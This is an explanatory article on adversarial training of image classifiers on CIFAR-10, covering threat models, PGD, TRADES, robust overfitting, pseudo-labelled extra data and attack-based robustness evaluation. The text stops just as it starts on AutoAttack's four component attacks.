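# Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and the effect of pseudo-labelled additional data on robustness benchmarks

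## CIFAR-10, adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Adversarial training is a way of training a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, to give the right answer even after someone has made small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Researchers compare most such methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs. Since 2019, many of the highest-scoring networks have been trained on far more images than CIFAR-10 contains. The additional images were at first photographs from the web, labelled by another classifier, and later came from generative models. The networks also grew larger over the same years, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the additional images.

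### The dataset

CIFAR-10 has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers per image. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a split of 50,000 training images (5,000 per class) and 10,000 test images (1,000 per class).

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took the pictures in CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection that groups at MIT and New York University had gathered by entering English nouns into search engines. Each picture's search term served as a rough label, but it was often wrong. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how the team paid students to weed out the mistakes. Each student checked all the pictures found by searching for the name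 of one class. A single term yielded only about 3,000 pictures, so the students also checked the results for narrower terms, such as cargo ship, ocean liner and frigate for ships. They kept a picture if it looked like a photograph, it showed a single prominent object of the class, and someone asked what was in it would probably name that class. Under their instructions, wrongly including a picture was a worse error than wrongly excluding one. The team then checked every label again and removed duplicates and near-duplicates.

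Some of the class boundaries are a little arbitrary. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and pickup trucks belong to neither. CIFAR-10's labels are reliable, though, while the tens of millions of similar pictures left in the parent collection lack reliable labels. Some of those pictures later became additional training data.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input slightly altered to make a classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported this effect in deep image-recognition networks. They searched for the change that most increased a network's error, and found changes that a person could hardly see. The same change could also fool a different network trained on a different subset of the data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Theorists are still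 studying the phenomenon. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with a picture of a panda that the network classifies correctly and a copy that looks identical to the human eye but gets a different answer.

Why should an invisible change matter so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that is mostly arithmetic. Consider a unit that multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may move each input by at most ε can move every one of them in the direction that its weight favours. If the weights have average magnitude m, the output rises by

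ε · m · n.

Each input changes by only ε, but the combined effect on the output grows with the number of inputs, n. For a CIFAR-10 image with colour values scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255 (the usual limit), adversarial changes shift the output by about 96 times the average weight magnitude, m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have similar magnitude, random changes typically shift the output by ε · m · √n, or about 1.7m, which is roughly 1/55 of the adversarial shift. A network can therefore be barely affected by random noise and still misclassify images when an attacker chooses the changes.

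Deep networks are not linear, so the calculation only approximates them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks behave linearly enough for it to apply, and their main evidence was that an attack built on this assumption worked. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a single step of size 0.1 (a scale that does not convert directly to 8/255) raised one convolutional network's error rate to 87.15%, with an average confidence of 96.6% in its wrong answers.

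### What the attacker may do

Calling a classifier robust means little without specifying the attacks considered. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In most CIFAR-10 work, the attacker aims to cause any wrong answer rather than a particular one, and has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the network, including its parameters. Carlini and colleagues justify assuming this access with a principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

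The capabilities need a limit, since an attacker who could repaint the whole picture could turn a frog into a ship, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Researchers usually set the limit on the difference δ between the altered and the original image, and measure that difference in one of two ways:

ℓ∞ distance: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

ℓ2 distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

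Here i runs over the 3,072 colour values. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one value, while the ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which combines all the changes. The attacker may use any δ whose distance is at most ε. The standard limits on CIFAR-10 are ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 for ℓ2, with colour values running from 0 to 1.

Each colour value in an image is stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps. If a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 200, the attacker can set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208. The attacker can change each of the other 1,023 pixels independently within the same limit. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0, because colours have to stay within the valid range.

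Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, an attacker could change one colour value by about 127 steps and leave the rest alone, or change every value by only 2.3 steps. Moving all 3,072 values by eight steps gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, well over the limit. Robust accuracy under one distance is therefore a poor guide to robust accuracy under the other. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below refer to ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255.

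Researchers choose these limits so that the true class should stay the same, not to represent real attackers, who might rotate an object or put a sticker on it. Carlini and colleagues call the resulting threat model "highly limited", but they defend its use because a classifier that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. Success under small changes does not guarantee robustness to other attacks, so on this view a CIFAR-10 robustness score is a minimum requirement. The threat model is also practical because everyone can test against the same precise definition.

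### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Let f(x) be the class that a network assigns to image x, let y be the correct class, and let N be the number of test images. Write 1{…} for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Then

clean accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1{ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ }

robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1{ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under every allowed change. The allowed changes include no change at all, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so one percentage point is 100 images.

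Robust accuracy is hard to measure mainly because the condition must hold for every δ. Even if the attacker had to use whole colour steps, each of an image's 3,072 values could have up to 17 options, giving up to roughly 10 to the power of 3,780 altered versions. Attacks normally work with continuous values, which makes the number infinite. Random sampling does not help much. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no efficient general method is known.

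Researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack, a procedure that searches for a harmful δ, and counting the images the network still classifies correctly. A successful search proves that an image is not robust, but a failed one may have missed a harmful change that a better search would find. The score is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, lists a network from the same work at 44.04%.

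Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof shows that no change within the limit causes misclassification, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The two are close for one small network on RobustBench, at 32.24% and 32.64%, but that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### The networks

Most of the scores in this field come from wide residual networks, or WideResNets. A residual network is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum. Early versions were extremely deep and thin, with few feature channels (the filtered versions of the image that one layer passes to the next). *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced shallower networks with more channels in each layer. A 40-layer network with four times the original width was more accurate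 on CIFAR-10 than a thin 1,001-layer network with a similar number of parameters, and it trained eight times faster.

In the name WRN-d-w, d is the depth in convolutional layers and w is the width factor, so WRN-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers and ten times the original width. The number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to depth and to the square of width. Zagoruyko and Komodakis report 8.9 million parameters for WRN-40-4 and 36.5 million for WRN-28-10. The same layer plan gives about 46 million for WRN-34-10 and about 267 million for WRN-70-16. WRN-70-16 is therefore about seven times the size of WRN-28-10, so when papers use different networks, model size as well as training data can affect the comparison.

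### The puzzle, and the idea of a pseudo-label

An ordinarily trained WRN-28-10 classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, but its robust accuracy on RobustBench is 0.0%. For almost every image it gets right, the attacks find a change of at most eight colour steps that causes a misclassification.

Adversarial training greatly improved robust accuracy but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. Adding more images brought another large improvement in robust accuracy. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 web images to the original 50,000 training images. The top entry on the leaderboard used 300 million generated images.

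| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 only | WRN-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 only (Mądry and colleagues) | WRN-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial, with 500,000 web images (Carmon and colleagues) | WRN-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Adversarial, with 300 million generated images | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

These rows differ in more than their data, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the additional images. But other leaderboard results make that effect hard to dismiss. Every entry above 58.09% either used additional images or built on a network that had used them. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) also allows a closer comparison between two WRN-70-16 networks. The one trained on CIFAR-10 alone reaches 57.14%, and the one that also used external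 photographs reaches 65.87%.

Additional images improve robustness only when the network is also trained against attacks. When Carmon and colleagues used their 500,000 web images in ordinary training, without attacks, clean accuracy was 96.4% and robust accuracy stayed at 0%.

Those web images had no reliable labels, and having people label half a million pictures is expensive, so Carmon and colleagues used a trained classifier instead. A label assigned this way is called a pseudo-label. Suppose a network trained on CIFAR-10's labelled images gives a new photograph a probability of 0.93 for "frog", 0.04 for "bird" and the remainder for the other eight classes. The photograph then joins the training set as a frog, without anyone checking the label. Some of these labels will be wrong. For example, a photograph of a pickup truck, which the students who built CIFAR-10 were supposed to reject,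 would still get one of the ten class names if it reached the classifier.

A network with no robustness can provide the labels for training a robust one, because it labels only unaltered photographs. An ordinary network classifies such photographs correctly about 95% of the time, at least when they resemble those in CIFAR-10.

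## How adversarial training works and why it overfits on 50,000 images

In ordinary training, a network receives an image, a loss function measures how far its answer is from the correct label, and an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss. Adversarial training attacks the image first, then trains the network on the attacked version with the original label. Each attack targets the current network, so the changes to a given image differ each time it is used in training.

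### The min-max objective

The usual loss is cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Mądry and colleagues expressed the aim of adversarial training in one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, x is an image, y is its correct class, S is the set of allowed changes and L is the loss. E is the average over images, in practice those in the training set. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most for a fixed network. In the outer problem, the trainer looks for parameters that keep the average of these worst-case losses low.

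If the worst-case loss for an image is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half of the probability under every allowed change, so no attack within the limit can succeed. Training can only approximate the worst-case loss by running an attack, so a low training loss does not guarantee that every attack within the limit will fail.

A second difficulty is that adjusting the parameters also changes which δ is worst, so training on the current worst δ might not reduce the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, a small step that reduces the loss at the worst δ, with δ held fixed, also reduces the worst-case loss. Its conditions don't strictly hold here, because common networks aren't smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that the method works anyway, since the loss on attacked training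 images fell steadily in their experiments.

### Projected gradient descent, one colour value at a time

The attack they chose is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the following update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓ L contains 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value in the image, and each gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Ordinary training computes gradients for the parameters, while PGD holds the parameters fixed and changes the image. The function sgn keeps only each number's sign, +1 or −1, because an ℓ∞ limit lets every colour value change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker has no reason to favour some over others. The step size α is usually 2/255, or two colour steps. The projection Π pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid colour range.

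PGD begins at a random point within the allowed set. Suppose a pixel's red value is 120, so that it may range from 112 to 128, and the random start puts it at 125. Its first five steps might look like this:

| Step | Direction that raises the loss | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 125 |
| 1 | up | 127 | 127 |
| 2 | up | 129 | 128 |
| 3 | up | 130 | 128 |
| 4 | down | 126 | 126 |
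| 5 | down | 124 | 124 |

The direction can reverse, as it does at step 4, because the other 3,071 values are also changing and affect how the network responds to red. Ten steps can move a value by 20 colour steps in total, more than the 16 between the two ends of the range, so the starting point doesn't limit where the value can finish.

To test how close PGD gets to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual test images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. A δ with a much higher loss could still exist where gradients don't lead. The result suggests that one run per image is enough for training, especially since each image gets a new random start each time it comes up. The run does need more than a single large step, because networks trained on one-step attacks at ε = 8/255 learned to handle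 those particular changes and had no robustness to PGD.

### Why it costs about ten times as much

Each PGD step needs a new gradient, which takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network. Ordinary training computes one gradient per image in each epoch. Training with a ten-step attack computes eleven, ten to build the adversarial example and one to update the parameters. Over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that comes to 110 million gradient computations instead of 10 million. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) also puts the typical slowdown at more than tenfold.

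Fewer steps would take less compute, but Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) warn in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that training with fewer than seven often produces a network whose gradients mislead the attack. Such a network looks robust until someone tries a better attack. They saw no significant benefit from using more than ten steps. Researchers still use ten steps of 2/255, for example Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*.

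### TRADES

The objective above trains only on attacked images, and clean accuracy suffers. Zhang and colleagues proposed a different loss, TRADES, which treats accuracy and stability as separate goals. They began by splitting the robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. An image counts towards it either because the network gets the unaltered image wrong, or because the network gets the unaltered image right and some allowed change flips the answer. No image can belong to both groups, so

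robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of all images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. One WRN-34-10 network had a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.61% against 20-step PGD (with ε = 0.031, just under 8/255). Its robust error of 43.39% therefore consisted of 15.08% natural error and 28.31% boundary error, so nearly two thirds of its failures were on images it had classified correctly before the attack.

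Gradient descent can't minimize either error directly, because each image contributes either 0 or 1 and a tiny change to the parameters usually leaves both errors unchanged. Training therefore replaces each error with a smooth upper bound. For natural error, this bound is an ordinary classification loss.

The boundary error is easiest to see with two classes, where the network gives a score f(x) that is positive for one class and negative for the other. If an altered image x′ gets a different answer from x, the two scores have opposite signs and their product is negative. Now take a smooth, decreasing function φ that never goes below 0 and is at least 1 at zero. For any positive number λ, the quantity

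max over x′ of φ( f(x) · f(x′) / λ )

is at least 1 whenever a flip is possible and at least 0 otherwise. It can therefore never be smaller than the 0-or-1 count, and adding it to the classification loss gives an upper bound on robust error that an optimiser can reduce.

For ten classes, Zhang and colleagues extended the formula by analogy, a step they describe as heuristic. Researchers now usually write it as

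TRADES loss = CE(f(x), y) + β · max over δ ∈ S of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

where f(x) is now the list of ten class probabilities and CE is cross-entropy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pₖ · log(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when two lists of probabilities p and q agree and grows as they diverge. PGD again searches for δ, this time to maximise the divergence. Since the divergence has zero gradient at the unaltered image, the search starts from a tiny random displacement. The second term does not involve the label y, so it can also use images that nobody has labelled.

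The weight β, which corresponds to 1/λ, controls how much clean accuracy the network gives up for stability. Zhang and colleagues varied it on ResNet-18, a smaller residual network with 18 layers:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

They set β to 1 and 6 in their main experiments, and later CIFAR-10 work usually sets it to 5 or 6. They also showed with a toy example that accuracy and robustness can conflict. In the example, points lie on a line, and their labels alternate between positive and negative over stretches of length ε. A classifier that labels every unperturbed point correctly has a robust error of 100%, because an attacker can flip every answer. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a robust error of only 50%. CIFAR-10 classes are presumably not interleaved this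 finely, so the example proves only that a conflict is possible.

### Robust overfitting

Both losses are computed on the training images, and a low loss there is useful only if it carries over to new images. Researchers routinely train ordinary deep networks for as long as they can, and test accuracy rarely suffers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this pattern does not hold for adversarial training.

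Rice and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 against ten-step PGD for 200 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test set reached 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then fell by 8.2 percentage points to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so anyone who tracked only clean accuracy would have missed the problem.

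A network trained with the TRADES loss also overfit, and its robust accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.4%. The same pattern appeared under an ℓ2 limit and on other image datasets. The drop was much larger on ImageNet, a large set of higher-resolution photographs, where robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5% at ε = 4/255.

The decline starts when the learning rate drops, so Rice and colleagues tried several gentler schedules. The resulting curves were smoother but still declined, and their peaks were lower. Network size could also contribute to the decline, since large networks can memorise more. Wider networks did better both at their best epoch and at the end of training, but a large gap between the two remained at every width.

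They then trained PreAct ResNet-18 with standard remedies for overfitting. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties discourage large parameters, Cutout blanks out a square patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The table shows robust accuracy at the best setting they found for each method.

| Remedy | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% |
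| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 pseudo-labelled web images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Keeping the network from its best epoch, with none of these remedies, gave 53.3% robust accuracy. The penalties and the image changes barely improved on that figure, if at all, and none of them maintained it to the end of training. When Rice and colleagues made them strong enough to prevent overfitting, the network no longer learned well. Only the additional images raised peak robust accuracy substantially, though it then varied by several points from one epoch to the next.

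### Early stopping and the validation set

Early stopping means saving copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and keeping the one with the highest robust accuracy. If someone uses the test set to pick the best of 200 checkpoints, the test score they report for it is partly luck. The test images also no longer represent unseen images, because they were used to select the network.

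The remedy is to choose the checkpoint with a validation set, a group of images used for nothing else. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images for this purpose. The checkpoint they chose scored 53.1% on the test set, and the highest test score of any checkpoint was 53.3%. The bias was small in this case, but their figure of 56.8% for the larger network comes from a checkpoint chosen on the test set.

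Early stopping also made TRADES look like less of an advance over plain adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES and listed 47.0% for plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues stopped plain adversarial training at its best epoch, tested it with the same kind of attack, and got 57.7%. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from new algorithms.

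Gowal and colleagues disagreed. They applied early stopping to both methods on a WRN-28-10 and measured robust accuracy of 51.91% for TRADES and 50.80% for plain adversarial training. The choice of attack probably explains part of the dispute. Their two networks were level against 40-step PGD, at 53.85% and 53.87%, and TRADES was ahead only under a stronger combination of attacks. TRADES does seem to help, but by about one point, much less than a network can lose by training too long.

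Stopping early has a drawback, because it ends training before the network has finished learning. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that a PreAct ResNet-18 stopped near epoch 100 withstood attacks on only about 60% of its training images, about 20 percentage points lower than at epoch 200. A better remedy would let training continue without the decline in robustness on test images.

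### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, θ′, whose parameters (also called weights) are a running average of the ones in training:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Training continues on θ as usual, and researchers test and keep θ′. The averaging adds negligible computation. In their final models, Gowal and colleagues set τ to 0.995 per 1,024 images, so the average covers roughly the last 200 updates of that size, or about four epochs of CIFAR-10.

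In their experiments, averaging added 1.41 points of robust accuracy without additional data and 0.73 points with web images. It also kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point matters less. Averaging doesn't remove the overfitting, since an average of overfitted networks is likely to be overfitted too. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) therefore proposes that averaging works better when something else has already reduced robust overfitting. The two gains are slightly at odds with this proposal, because the larger one came without web images, when overfitting should be worse.

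Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the network's parameters as well as its images. The idea came from an experiment in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* that shifted a trained network's parameters in random directions and recorded how fast the loss on attacked images rose. Up to the best epoch, the loss was flat, meaning that the shifts changed it little. As training continued and the gap between training and test accuracy widened, the loss became steeper. Early stopping, TRADES and pseudo-labelled images all produced flatter losses than plain adversarial training.

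The method seeks flatness directly. For each batch of images, it does the following:

1. Run PGD to create adversarial examples.
2. Shift the parameters in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch, with the shift in each layer limited to a small fraction γ of that layer's size (0.5% or 1% in the main experiments).
3. Compute the usual training update at the shifted parameters.
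4. Apply the update and take the shift back out.

The network has to perform well even when its parameters are shifted slightly, so it can't as easily rely on finely tuned responses to individual training images. One step is enough to find the shift, so training takes only about 8% longer.

On PreAct ResNet-18, weight perturbation raised robust accuracy from 52.79% to 55.39% at the best epoch and from 44.44% to 54.73% at the last, so the decline between them shrank from more than eight points to less than one. Under AutoAttack, a more demanding test, a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES improved from 53.08% to 56.17%. Random perturbations brought almost no benefit, so the direction matters. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that large perturbations reduce robustness because the network then uses capacity to withstand them. It attributed the method's gain mainly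 to the suppression of robust overfitting, which fits the PreAct ResNet-18 results, where the last epoch gained about four times as much as the best one. For the pseudo-labelling method of Carmon and colleagues, weight perturbation raised the AutoAttack score only from 59.53% to 60.05%, perhaps because the additional images had already suppressed much of the overfitting.

### What the network learns too late

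These remedies work without settling why the decline happens. Recent studies have looked at what changes inside the network after its best epoch.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, point to features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both automobile and truck. They help a network under attack rule out frogs and ships, but they also raise its score for "truck" when the picture shows an automobile. The training label assigns all the probability to one class, so any score for "truck" adds to the loss. On this account, the network uses shared features while its loss is high, then drops them late in training, which reduces the loss further but makes the network less robust on new images.

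To test this, Wei and colleagues measured which features contributed to each class score on attacked test images, and how much those contributions overlapped between classes. In a 200-epoch run, the overlap grew until the best epoch, epoch 108, and had shrunk markedly by the end. When a second network supplied soft labels, which spread some probability over related classes, the overlap hardly shrank and robust overfitting was milder. This evidence is mostly correlational, although they support it with a mathematical model in which shared features help robustness and are lost first.

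Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked CIFAR-10's training images by how often a network got them wrong during training. After the learning-rate drop, robust accuracy on the hardest 10,000 began to climb just as test robust accuracy began to fall, while accuracy on the easiest 10,000 stayed flat. So the late progress on the training set came largely from the hard images.

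That progress looks like memorisation. Lee and colleagues found that a network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when they were included in training, but 0% when they were left out. Easy images showed no such gap. In another experiment, they trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest images. Ordinary training reached 77.60% clean accuracy, about the same as with the 10,000 easiest, but adversarial training reached only 8.68% robust accuracy, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

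Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, although it lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest reduced robust accuracy to 49.71%. These results are consistent with the idea that memorising the hard images does harm. Additional data usually helps, so the gain from removing a fifth of the training set suggests that the kind of image matters as well as the number. Pruning is still a poor remedy, because robustness started to fall again once Lee and colleagues removed more than about 20% of the images, and the best cut-off varied with ε. They therefore prefer to keep the hard images and soften their labels, more strongly for harder ones.

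The two explanations are compatible, since a network that stops using shared features and memorises awkward images would show both patterns. Wei and colleagues accept that memorisation may play a part. Both groups also found that robust overfitting gets worse as ε grows towards 8/255, which helps explain why it mostly doesn't affect ordinary training, where ε is zero. The question remains open. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists both steep losses and memorisation as key factors, and describes early stopping and weight averaging as only partial remedies.

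### The gap between training and test images

*Does Order Matter* (2026) distinguishes robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy on test images during training, from the broader problem of robust generalisation, where a network withstands attacks on its training images but not on new ones. After 200 epochs, the PreAct ResNet-18 in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* had a robust accuracy of 84% on the training images and 43% on the test images. This gap of 41 points compares with a gap of less than 10 points in ordinary training.

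The network is therefore large enough, and the optimiser good enough, for it to become robust on most of the 50,000 training images. The gap between training and test images is much smaller at the best epoch, when robust accuracy is about 60% and 53% respectively, but only because the network has not yet fitted the training set. Nearly a hundred further epochs raised robust accuracy by more than 20 points on the training images and lowered it by about 10 on the test images. Test robustness is thus low largely because the network generalises poorly. With only 5,000 examples per class, it can reduce its loss by learning patterns that hold only for those examples. More images would make that harder, and Huang and colleagues consider large numbers of generated images arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far.

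## How robustness is measured: from PGD to AutoAttack and RobustBench

Until 2020, most researchers measured robust accuracy with some version of PGD, often one similar to the attack used in training. They chose the attack's settings themselves, and a poor choice could inflate the score.

### What makes a PGD test weak

A PGD attack with too few steps, or with very small ones, may stop before it reaches a change that fools the network. If the steps are too large, the attack jumps back and forth without settling on the worst change. A single run can also end at a point where every small move lowers the loss, even though a worse change exists elsewhere within the limit. Evaluators therefore often repeat PGD from several random starts and count an image as broken if any run succeeds.

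Carmon and colleagues looked for the settings that did the most damage to their own network, the one trained with 500,000 web images. With five random starts, they measured these robust accuracies:

| Number of steps | Step size 0.005 | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63.4% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| 40 | 62.8% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| 60 | 62.6% | 62.5% | 62.8% |

Colour values run from 0 to 1, so a step of 0.01 is about 2.5 levels on the usual 0–255 scale. Using 20 starts instead of two, with 40 steps of 0.01, lowered the score from 62.7% to 62.3%. All this tuning changed the score by only about one point. The same network later scored 59.53% under AutoAttack, so most of the overestimate had another cause.

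A 1,000-step PGD attack is not necessarily much stronger than a 50-step one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that with a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and such small steps don't give better results.

### Vanishing gradients and gradient masking

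The choice of loss can matter far more. PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the image is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ (summed over the wrong classes i)

Here zᵢ is the network's raw score (logit) for class i, pᵢ is the probability of class i computed from the logits, and y is the correct class. If the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, then 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities are close to 0, and so is the whole gradient.

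If a two-class network scores the correct class 5 points higher than the other, the correct class gets a probability of 99.3%, and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 doesn't change its answer for any image, so its true robust accuracy stays the same. But the lead grows to 500 points, and the probability of the wrong class falls to about 10^−217, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then gets a gradient of exactly zero and has no direction to follow.

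Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Almost every entry in its gradient was zero. An attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before running PGD was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

This is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist within the limit but the network's gradients don't lead an attack to them. Masking can also arise when a network rounds its inputs, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, or when it has random components, which make the gradient noisy. A training method that rewards resistance to one particular attack can produce masking as a side effect, as training on one-step attacks does. One warning sign is that an attack without access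 to gradients does better than an attack that uses them.

### The MultiTargeted attack

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, showed how much a network's score can fall even when the usual checks find no gradient masking. They had also trained on web images, and their best network scored 63.65% against a 20-step attack. PGD with 200 steps and 20 random starts lowered that to 61.10%, and the MultiTargeted attack lowered it further to 56.30%.

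The PGD attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that they accept any wrong answer. MultiTargeted takes one wrong class t at a time and runs PGD to reduce the margin

z_y − z_t,

the lead of the correct class over t. Once the margin is negative, the network prefers t to the correct class and the attack has succeeded. For a picture of a frog, the attack first pushes the network towards "airplane", then separately towards "automobile", and so on through all nine wrong classes. Uesato and colleagues used 200 steps and 20 starts for each class, which comes to 36,000 gradient computations per image. Their untargeted PGD needed 4,000.

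The extra computation doesn't explain the difference. Uesato and colleagues also tried untargeted PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 starts. This took 100,000 gradient computations per image but did slightly worse than the version with 4,000. They also plotted the loss around four images for which MultiTargeted had found adversarial examples and PGD had not. Over a large part of the allowed set, the untargeted gradient pointed away from the region containing the adversarial examples. Targeting a fixed class changes the gradient, so a run can reach regions that untargeted PGD misses.

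The check for gradient masking was SPSA, an attack that uses the network's outputs to estimate which way to change the image, without computing gradients. The network's accuracy was 64.9% against SPSA, higher than against PGD, so there was no sign of masking. MultiTargeted still broke almost 5% of the test images that PGD had not, which shows that a network can pass a gradient-free check even when its measured robustness is badly inflated.

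### AutoAttack's four parts

MultiTargeted takes a lot of compute, and its users still have to choose a step size and other settings. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needed no tuning, so that results from different groups would be comparable. Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings.

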